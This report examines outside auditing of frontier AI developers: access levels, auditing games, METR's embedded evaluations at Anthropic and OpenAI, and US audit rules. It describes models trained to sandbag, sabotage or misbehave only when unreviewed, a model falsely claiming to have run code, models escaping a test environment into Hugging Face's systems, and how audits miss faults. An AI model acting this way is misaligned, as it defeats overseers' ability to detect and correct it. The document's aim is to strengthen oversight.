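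Black-box tests still have an advantage over reading documents because they produce evidence about the system itself. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* treats them as the minimum for an informative audit and notes that they carry fewer risks for the developer than deeper access.

Grey-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. If auditors can see the probability the model assigns to each word, they can tell whether a change to the question has made a harmful answer more likely, and use that to choose the next change.

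White-box access allows three further kinds of test:

- **Stronger attacks.** Auditors can calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output. This can uncover failures triggered by strings of apparent gibberish that a person would be very unlikely to try.
- **Fine-tuning**, which means training the model a little further. A harmful ability that the developer tried to train away may return after a few examples, so auditors can check whether it has really gone.
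- **Interpretability**, the study of a model's internal workings. Suppose an auditor worries that a chatbot changes its answers to suit a user's politics. If the auditor cannot detect the user's politics anywhere in the model's internal activity, that is stronger evidence against the problem than a set of even-handed answers. It is still not proof, because a better detector might succeed.

Outside-the-box access lets auditors examine causes that tests on the finished model may not reveal. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who inspected widely used training datasets and found hateful and child-abuse-related material that others had overlooked. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators could also search training records for worrying behaviour. They add that testing a final model before release typically requires only API access.

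### When deeper access did not help

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which auditors did badly even with access to the models' internals. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran the game with the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models. It trained two of them to score below their ability on some tests, while the other three had odd habits that did not affect their scores.

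The auditors spent 160 person-hours and classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed a faulty model and wrongly classified all three sound ones as faulty. After another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they had two right, while random guessing would have got two or three.

Anthropic's March 2025 game included no sound models, so it could not reveal this tendency to raise false alarms. Taylor and colleagues found that training on a single correct example restored the faulty models' full performance. But it sometimes improved the sound models too, so it was better for repairing faulty models than for identifying them.

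In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested access on a larger scale, with 56 models and 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. The auditor was an automated agent run by Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. It could chat with each model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

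| Extra tool (selected) | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None, chat only | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes varied texts for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model sets up varied conversations in which the target writes the user's side | 53.2% |
| Helper model writes varied openings for the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Adjusting the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

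The three best tools were all black-box, although they let the agent do more than an ordinary chat window does. White-box tools helped somewhat on the models that were easiest to audit, but on average made results slightly worse on the models trained most effectively not to confess. Trying to make the models more honest often led them to confess to faults they did not have, which sent the agent after false leads.

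These results qualify the argument for white-box access but don't refute it, because access helps only if the auditor has the skill to use it. The agent often misused or ignored its tools, and it never used the basic text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it. Sheshadri and colleagues think this problem may shrink as agents improve. Human specialists might already get more out of the same information.

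The evidence for fine-tuning is more favourable. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) built five pairs of models. One model in each pair had a fault that appeared only when its instructions suggested that nobody would review its answers. Ten kinds of black-box attack did not distinguish the faulty models from the sound ones.

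The researchers then trained every model on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but let only about 5 per cent of the adjustable parameters change. In all five pairs, the model that already had the behaviour learned it more readily. An auditor can therefore detect such a fault without knowing what triggers it, but must first suspect the behaviour to write the examples. Some developers already let customers fine-tune models through an API, so they could offer auditors this kind of test without handing over the weights.

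### Automated auditors

Automated agents can run far more tests than people can. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that a single agent found the planted objective that the four human teams had investigated in 13 per cent of attempts. When an agent failed, it had often fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42 per cent. The researchers had also used this game to develop the agents, so these figures may overstate the agents' ability.

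A human reviewer can make a large difference to an automated audit. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of Anthropic's pre-release audit on two benign models and three they had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated tool generated about 2,100 test conversations. A researcher then reviewed the results and classified all five models correctly within two hours.

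The tool's summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its records contained clear evidence against the other two, but averaging thousands of conversations hid it. The researcher found this evidence by reading the conversations with the most worrying scores. This was a fairly easy test, since nobody had trained the saboteurs to avoid detection, and Anthropic both built the models and audited them.

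An automated auditor's score can also depend heavily on its instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) studied Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents a scenario to test another and further models grade the result. The behaviours it tested for included cheating on impossible coding tasks, scored from 1 to 10. When the researchers gave the auditing model records of how the target had behaved in a related test, one average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1. A short description of that test was enough to produce most of the effect on cheating scores. Giving the auditor a real software project as inspiration cut another average from 4.8 to 1.3.

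The target model was the same before and after each change. A developer could therefore get a better score by choosing a different set-up, much as a platform can choose a lenient benchmark under the Digital Services Act. Reports of automated audits need to describe the set-up, and comparisons between developers are fair only if the auditors use the same set-up.

### Security and trade secrets

The main objection to deeper access is that it could leak a company's models or methods. A rival could copy them, and criminals could remove the safeguards from a stolen model. Developers have also argued that auditors do not need such access. When Google lobbied the European Union over its AI Act in 2021, it said there would "always be better methods" of checking a system's performance, such as auditing its inputs and outputs, than "direct access to source code". Casper and colleagues call this claim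 unsubstantiated. The results of *AuditBench* give it some support when the auditors are automated agents, but the fine-tuning experiments are evidence against it.

Casper and colleagues propose several ways to limit leaks. Auditors could run white-box tests through a special API while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They could design their tests on a mock model and send them to the developer to run on the real one. For the most sensitive work, they could visit a secure room at the company, as international inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and professional rules would penalise anyone who disclosed secrets, as they do in financial auditing.

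None of these measures is perfect. Some combinations of internal data would let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so developers would need a way to challenge particular requests. Nobody has yet built an API that is both secure and flexible enough for every test. However, developers already accept a similar risk from their own staff, whom competitors regularly try to recruit. Security is a good reason not to give auditors copies of a model, but a much weaker reason to refuse them supervised access like that of the embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI.

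Auditors also need to keep their test questions confidential. According to Brundage and colleagues, companies often refuse to guarantee that they will not train on evaluation data. A model trained on an auditor's questions may later score better on them than it should.

### Testing conditions

The auditors in these games at least had a stable model and a working connection. Brundage and colleagues describe conditions in real evaluations as worse, as of January 2026. Evaluators had only days or weeks and faced severe limits on how many questions they could send. At a hypothetical limit of 100 conversations a day, the 2,100 conversations in Anthropic's sabotage game would take three weeks.

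Some faults in the developers' software appeared only after hours of testing, and very large models sometimes took so long to answer that the connection failed. Providers under heavy load could substitute a weaker version of the model without notice. Evaluators often could not tell when this had happened, so they could not be sure which version they had tested. Updates during the test period could make earlier results useless.

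Evaluators were also short of staff. In January 2026, METR, a non-profit evaluator, had roughly 21 to 50 staff, and Apollo Research, another, had about 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and an annual budget of £66 million. The evaluators had far less computing power than the developers' safety teams.

Even the deepest access that Brundage and colleagues knew of was modest. It included some models' written reasoning, model versions with fewer safeguards, a few internal documents and one staff interview.

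### A fault not found and a fault not there

An auditor may search a model and find no fault, but none of these methods can establish that it has none. As Brundage and colleagues put it, the worst behaviour an evaluation finds is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

If a model fails in a fraction *r* of conversations, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *r*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when *r* is about 3 ÷ *n*. So after 1,000 conversations without a failure, an auditor can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 0.3 per cent. A chatbot that has a million conversations a day could still fail in up to 3,000 of them.

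Even this limited assurance assumes that the test conversations are a random sample of real use. If a fault appears only in a situation that the auditor never tries, even a million clean results provide no evidence that the fault is absent.

Auditing games show how often auditors' methods miss a known fault, which helps readers judge a report that used the same methods and found none. Marks told VentureBeat that if people who are very good at finding hidden goals examine a model and find none, "that will provide some assurance". The amount of assurance depends on the auditors' record, access and time, so an audit report should state all three.

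Auditors who find planted faults may still miss natural ones, because planted faults can be easier to find. Training a model on one narrow behaviour often leaves clear traces in its internal activity, while a fault that develops over the whole course of training may be more diffuse. The method of planting also affects how hard a fault is to find. In *AuditBench*, the easiest and hardest groups of models had the same 14 behaviours. The agents succeeded in 51 per cent of runs on the easiest group, which had learned the behaviours from documents describing them, and in 22 per cent on the hardest, which had learned them from sample conversations.

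Planted faults can also be harder to find than natural ones, because the people who plant them may be trying to beat the auditors. A natural fault may show up in a model's written reasoning, but the opposing team in Taylor and colleagues' study trained the behaviour directly into the model, which left no such clue.

Kane and colleagues therefore also tried their method on faults that nobody had planted. One was the tendency of Qwen3.6, an openly available Chinese model, to claim that it had run computer code when it had not. They measured how much of a behaviour limited training brought out:

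recovered share = behaviour score after limited training ÷ behaviour score after full training

When they let 5 per cent of the parameters change, the recovered share was 0.64 for the false claims about code. It was zero for angry outbursts at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search had not found in the model. The method agreed with the search on all three behaviours. But the two zeros do not prove that Qwen3.6 would never do these things, because the only evidence of their absence is that two methods failed to find them.

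## Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Testing a model reveals little about how its developer uses it internally. Frontier developers now assign part of their own research and engineering to AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The danger depends on which company systems those agents can access and whether anyone would notice if they misbehaved. Outside evaluators embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to examine such questions.

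The non-profit METR, which studies whether AI developers are on track to lose control of their agents, did most of the early work. METR had no legal right of access, so it negotiated each engagement with the company, and the terms changed several times in just over a year.

### Reviewing Anthropic's own report

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a report on "sabotage risk", the danger that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It argued that this risk was very low but not negligible. METR assessed the argument in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

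METR relied on information from Anthropic. It read the full report alongside the redacted version, and also read an internal critique by another Anthropic team and samples of test data. It gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report or the work behind it. Anthropic staff answered in writing and in interviews. PwC had also started from its client's own account at Facebook, but METR went further by questioning Anthropic's reasoning and publishing its objections.

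Anthropic held that Opus 4 could not reliably conceal its reasoning on complex tasks. METR's main objection was that the model might pursue bad goals almost by instinct, without any written reasoning that someone could read. METR thought this unlikely, given how limited the model was, and agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low.

METR reported in a footnote that an earlier draft of its review listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, compared with three and nine in the published version. The counts fell partly because Anthropic had corrected its report in response. Corrections are a good result of a review, but a reader who sees only the final list gets a milder impression of the company's first attempt.

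Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on its redactions, which were small and mostly concerned training methods. METR considered them justified, but asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence that Opus 4 was not dramatically more capable than an earlier model. The final report described the kind of estimate METR had seen.

METR's next verdicts were less favourable. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the discussion of automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get accurate answers from such surveys.

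### The pilot with four companies

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited written reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, agreed with each one on which confidential facts METR could disclose, and then wrote a public report.

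METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether a company's agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It assessed whether agents had the means to do this, might attempt it, and could succeed despite the safeguards. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment but could not have made it hard to shut down. It expected that to change substantially within months.

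The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR called a meaningful improvement on earlier agreements. They saw a near-final draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. But METR also wrote that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and explained why:

- A company could withdraw at any point before it approved the use of its confidential information, and METR would not tell the public.
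- A company could redact or anonymise any confidential information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. Companies removed several interesting details that supported its main claims, and METR did not flag these cuts.
- METR depends on good working relationships with the companies. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and it challenged relatively few redactions.
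- In some cases METR left out an unflattering claim because the claim was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its assessment. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies.

The most serious of these weaknesses is that a company can withdraw without the public knowing. Readers know that four companies finished, but cannot tell whether a fifth began and dropped out because it disliked what METR was finding. Similarly, some New York employers paid for a bias audit and then declined to publish it. Being able to leave unnoticed also gives a company a strong bargaining position while it takes part.

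Leaving out weak claims is easier to defend, since any careful author does it. It would be a problem only if METR held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones. An evaluator that needs to be invited back has a reason to do this, perhaps without noticing. METR says it stands by its conclusions. It is also unusually open about the pressure, which helps readers judge how far to discount the report better than simply declaring independence would.

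### Short visits to Anthropic and OpenAI

The first embedded assessment took place at Anthropic in March 2026, after a member of Anthropic's staff suggested it. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several weaknesses the company had not known about.

The second followed an accident during internal testing at OpenAI, in which models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In July and August, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating what the models had done.

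Although the investigators worked on site, they could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They had so many records to analyze that they had to hand much of the work to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators who already had agreed access and knew the systems could investigate the next incident faster.

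### The team of six at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise soon afterwards. Anthropic also signed a voluntary accord with the White House that included a pledge on outside auditors or evaluators.

On 15 October Anthropic announced that METR's team had started. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators received company equipment and a place to work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that Anthropic cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors. The company therefore wants evaluators to see that material and give the public their reasoned conclusions. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports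 (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026), but it can require narrow redactions.

METR was still finishing some work under terms less favorable to it than these. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) appeared five days after the announcement, but the work had begun under an older agreement, and Anthropic could have blocked the review. The company asked for no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, but they had seen only Anthropic's internal report and called their work relatively lightweight.

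| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | Company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, February–March | Best internal models, their written reasoning, confidential information | No veto, but could redact confidential facts or withdraw silently |
| Review of misalignment risks, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact anything; made no redactions |
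| Assessment of research speed, November | Internal test scores, training metrics, staff | Could redact anything not public; removed most of the key evidence |
| Team of six, from October | Access like an employee's | No veto; can require narrow redactions |

The formal terms of a review do not predict how much of it the public gets to read. Anthropic had the most power to withhold material from the October review of misalignment, but withheld nothing. It had less power over the November assessment but withheld a lot, probably because that assessment drew on much more sensitive evidence. The right to redact matters more as evaluators gain more access.

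### Who pays the evaluators

METR relies on donations, though it has other income, including a small contract with the European AI Office. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million over six months. METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. No developer can therefore threaten to withhold a fee, as a factory in Gujarat once could with its auditor.

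But METR does use large amounts of free tokens, the credits that pay for running a model, for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations. With the donations it recently received, METR could probably buy many of these credits if a company withdrew them. It could not buy access to an unreleased model or a seat in Anthropic's offices, so its dependence on access matters more.

Accenture, a large consulting firm, will test Claude and its safeguards through Faculty, its specialist AI business. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) states that both firms expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic is therefore helping to fund its own evaluator's work. The company acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

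Accenture is also a major customer of Anthropic. Nine months earlier, Anthropic (2025) had announced that the two companies would form a joint business group, that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, and that tens of thousands of developers would use Anthropic's programming tool. Because Accenture is a business partner, its evaluations are second-party audits by the usual convention.

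As a customer, Accenture has some reason to look hard for faults, because a failure of Claude could harm its own clients. It is also large enough to survive the loss of any one partner. But it has built a business selling help with Claude, which a damning public report would hurt. A rule like New York's, which bars auditors that help distribute or use the tool, would exclude Accenture, and a strict reading would also exclude METR, since its engineers use Claude.

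Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR comes much closer to meeting this standard than Accenture, though neither meets it fully. Anthropic does at least give METR, its evaluator with the fewest commercial ties, more access and broader rights to publish than the others, which include the biosecurity group SecureBio.

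OpenAI has divided the work among Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. It announced the agreements in mid-November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026). Each evaluator has an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask the evaluator to delay a report.

Four teams bring a wider range of skills than one, and a disagreement between them could alert the public to a weak assessment. But a fixed scope can leave some areas that no team is responsible for, and OpenAI has a say in which ones, as HireVue did with its audit. OpenAI could also drop one assessor and still point to the other three. A report that appears several months late may also describe models the company has already replaced.

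No law requires Anthropic or OpenAI to keep any of these evaluators. For now, the main deterrent to ending an arrangement is the embarrassment it would cause a company that had publicly promised it.

### The November assessments

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because models that help build stronger models could leave people less time to notice and correct a problem.

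The work had begun on 12 August, two months before Anthropic announced the team of six. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR had access to test scores for unreleased models, internal measurements from training, and researchers who could explain the figures. METR said the access exceeded its expectations. Anthropic could still decline individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance.

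METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports its central finding as a judgment rather than a measurement. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on clearly specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

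Some of the evidence came from an index that combines scores on many tests. In METR's main analysis, the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other assumptions about how the difficulty of the tests varies gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Among causes other than AI, METR ruled out a faster increase in computing power for training, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. METR thought AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up by October, but it was very unsure of that figure.

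Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to protect information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR still acknowledged that readers had to trust its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

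The redactions left METR's main conclusions intact, so they do not look like an attempt to hide bad news, but they removed the information needed to test those conclusions. Facebook's 2021 privacy assessment was more secretive, since its public version hid the findings themselves. Still, METR's staff disagreed about how to interpret the evidence, and a second group of experts might interpret it differently again.

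The companion document, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), assessed a claim that Anthropic had made in August. Anthropic's risk policy includes an early-warning threshold for the automation of research. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

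METR could question Anthropic's claim because it had read a private version of the company's report. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 in the private version and considered it more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

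An outsider with only the public report could not have found this difference, which is a strong argument for deep access. METR deserves credit for publishing a conclusion that Anthropic had avoided, and Anthropic deserves some for letting the comparison appear. However, Anthropic had set the threshold, measured its own distance from it and worded the public result. METR could only object afterwards, and Anthropic did not have to act on the objection.

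### What followed

AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year before, which is a firmer and broader claim than METR made. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its risk policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details could show other laboratories how to speed up their own development.

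Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business and science, then asked Anthropic for the full, unredacted report. The company declined, saying that publication could speed up its competitors. Byrne (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, replied on 4 December that this was no reason to refuse a confidential copy, and asked for one by 11 December. He wrote that Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that developers put competition ahead of public safety.

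Byrne's distinction is sound, because a fear of helping competitors can justify keeping a fact out of a published report but is a weaker reason for keeping it from a public body that can hold it in confidence. Anthropic could reply that every additional reader raises the risk of a leak. But it already accepts that risk with METR, which it chose, so the dispute is partly about who decides which outsiders see the evidence.

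### The case for embedding

Charnock and colleagues, writing in September 2026 before METR's team of six had arrived, argue that evaluators who work in a developer's offices can follow up on unexpected findings. If they notice something odd in a log, they can ask the engineer who wrote the code, look at a related system and change the plan, whereas remote evaluators can usually examine only what the company has prepared. Working on site can also keep sensitive material safer, because it doesn't have to leave the building.

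They would have evaluators begin by examining how the developer monitors its agents, what it prevents them from doing, and whether its models pursue the goals the developer intended. Evaluators should have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the developer should explain any refusal of access. The assessments should be continuous, with a detailed public report at least every quarter. The developer should name a senior employee responsible for its response and publish a plan for carrying out the recommendations it accepts.

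The main drawbacks are distraction and leaks. Evaluators take up engineers' time, and people working in a company's offices will overhear secrets unrelated to their task. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting evaluators, supervising them, keeping them apart from unrelated work and temporarily barring them from some later jobs. Companies may also fear lawsuits if evaluators discover wrongdoing. Such discoveries would benefit the public, but the fear of them could lead a company to narrow the scope of an assessment.

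Experience so far partly supports this case. One person found weaknesses in three weeks that Anthropic's own staff had missed, and deep access in the autumn revealed a difference between the public and private versions of a risk report. There is no comparable evidence yet that embedding evaluators makes a developer change course on something it wants to do. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. But nobody without the redacted evidence can repeat the November assessment.

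### The case against

Daily contact with a company keeps an embedded evaluator well informed, but it can also make the evaluator sympathetic to the company. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), published in September in response to Amodei's promise, answers "No" and makes four main objections.

METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts where it can and disclose the rest. Disclosure helps readers judge a report, but it does not remove the influence of these ties. A ban on them, like a complete ban on shareholdings, could leave too few qualified people. METR could reduce the problem by considering these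 ties when it assigns staff to evaluate a company.

The second objection is that there are too few evaluators. SE Gyges puts METR's staff at about 35, against thousands at Anthropic, and doubts that more than a handful evaluate models. That doubt is exaggerated, since METR lists more than two dozen technical staff. But six people cannot follow everything that thousands of employees and their AI agents do. By comparison, PwC sent thirteen people to Facebook for its first assessment, which covered only privacy.

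The third is about money. SE Gyges regards free tokens as payment in kind, because tokens are what the companies sell. SE Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding to a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. That money came from Coefficient Giving, a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. SE Gyges suspects that the foundation expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof. Even if the suspicion were correct, the tie would be much weaker than Accenture's, because Anthropic itself does not control the money.

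The last objection is that Anthropic can end the arrangement whenever it likes. This may be the most serious of the four objections, because the others would matter less without it, though SE Gyges treats it as the least serious. METR's account of its pilot shows that METR adjusted its behaviour to keep companies willing to cooperate, although it had no financial stake in them. A larger team with no friends at Anthropic and no free tokens would feel the same pressure if the company could dismiss it.

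METR's published criticisms of Anthropic are evidence against the charge that it is no check at all. In May it found Anthropic's case inadequate, and in November, when its access was deepest, it disputed Anthropic's position on the threshold. These few published criticisms cannot show how many others METR softened, but an evaluator that existed only to reassure the public would be unlikely to publish them.

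### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei cited banking as a precedent for embedded evaluators, and in October Anthropic likened METR's team to the examiners US regulators station inside large banks. SE Gyges calls the comparison a deception that could undermine real regulation. How accurate the comparison is depends on which of a bank examiner's powers METR's team has.

Charnock and colleagues cite section 481 of title 12 of the US Code as a precedent. It lets examiners of national banks look into all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath. Other federal laws make it a crime to corruptly obstruct an examination and allow the regulator to order changes, impose fines and remove bank officers.

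| | Bank examiner | METR's team at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Access to records | Legal right | Anthropic's agreement |
| Questions to staff | Can require answers under oath | Staff cooperate under the agreement |
| Power to order changes | Held by the examiner's agency | None |
| Publication | Reports are normally confidential | METR publishes, subject to redactions |
| Who can end it | The agency, not the bank | Anthropic |
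| Who pays | Banks, through compulsory fees | Donors, plus free tokens from developers |

Like bank examiners, the outside evaluators work inside the company, read its documents, talk to its staff and learn over time how it operates. Amodei described this part of the precedent accurately, but the legal position is almost the opposite. A regulator can punish a bank that shuts out its examiner, whereas Anthropic would face only public criticism, such as a blog post, if it shut out its evaluators.

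SE Gyges overstates one difference between bank examiners and METR, since prosecutors and courts, not examiners, send bankers to prison. But bankers take an examiner's questions seriously because the examiner's agency can act on the answers, and METR has no such agency behind it.

The table also shows that METR has two advantages over bank examiners. METR can publish its findings, whereas depositors seldom see an examiner's report on their bank. The other advantage concerns funding, since banks pay for their own supervision. This causes less trouble than PwC's fee from Facebook did, because a bank cannot refuse the charge or switch to a more lenient examiner. The comparison suggests that whether a company can dismiss its evaluator matters more than who pays.

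Anthropic could close some of the gap by contract. It could commit to a fixed term, agree not to dismiss the team without publishing a reason, let an outside arbitrator settle disputes over redactions, and allow METR to pass unredacted findings to a regulator in confidence. SE Gyges similarly complains that Anthropic could have given an auditor enforceable rights but chose not to. Only a legislature, however, could give METR the power to question staff under oath, fine Anthropic, or stop it from using a dangerous model.

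## American audit requirements for frontier developers

No US federal law requires frontier developers to undergo an outside audit. Six companies have each promised the White House to hire an auditor by the end of 2026. Illinois has passed the first state law requiring yearly audits, starting in 2028, and its terms are much more specific than the companies' promise.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, after a meeting with President Donald Trump, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", also known as the White House accord. The White House now lists SpaceX, which owns xAI, in xAI's place. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, and Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*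 (2026) describe four commitments:

- The company adopts internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
- An internal team with enough authority watches for risks, such as a model breaking into other computer systems.
- Outside auditors or evaluators assess whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the company's board reviews the findings and the company's response.

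*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcing it.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed that by 31 December it would form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies made a weaker promise about their boards. According to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, they "will aim" to have an independent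 committee review compliance by the same date.

These dates let a company hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards for the auditor to apply. The company might then ask the auditor to help write them, and the auditor would later be checking its own work. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found much, because the agreement sets no deadline for finishing an audit.

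### What the accord leaves open

*Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) points out that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Anthropic could apparently choose either METR or Accenture, although Accenture has a large business selling services related to Claude.

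A definition was already available. Eleven days before the signing, more than 100 researchers, practitioners and heads of organisations had endorsed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). Under its conditions, a developer may not own or govern its evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment may depend on the findings. It also calls for evaluators to disclose their methods, their access and the terms of their work.

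The published accounts of the accord mention no duty to release an auditor's findings. If the findings are bad, the internal team is supposed to deal with them under the board committee's supervision, and nobody outside the company can order a correction.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of conflicts, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would gain from rules that favour accredited firms. Another professional auditor makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), whose summary mentions protecting auditors who do the work properly "from being undercut by those who don't". The gaps both articles describe are real, despite the writers' evident commercial interest. Undercutting was a problem in Gujarat, where some audits sold for far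 less than a proper one cost.

The accord also has defenders. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls it in many ways a positive step towards self-regulation, but says that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered. The accord should also put auditors into six companies within about three months, whereas the audit duty for Illinois developers starts about eighteen months after the law's signing.

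A public promise can have legal force even without a special enforcement mechanism. The FTC's original case against Facebook was about broken privacy promises, and a developer that advertised an independent audit but never held one might face a similar case. However, a vague promise is hard to break. Also, when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

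### Illinois SB 315

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) on 6 July 2026. The law requires a yearly audit, which *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. Parts of the law take effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

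The duty applies to "large frontier developers". The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines these as companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The computing total includes any later training the developer adds to an earlier model. Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies covered.

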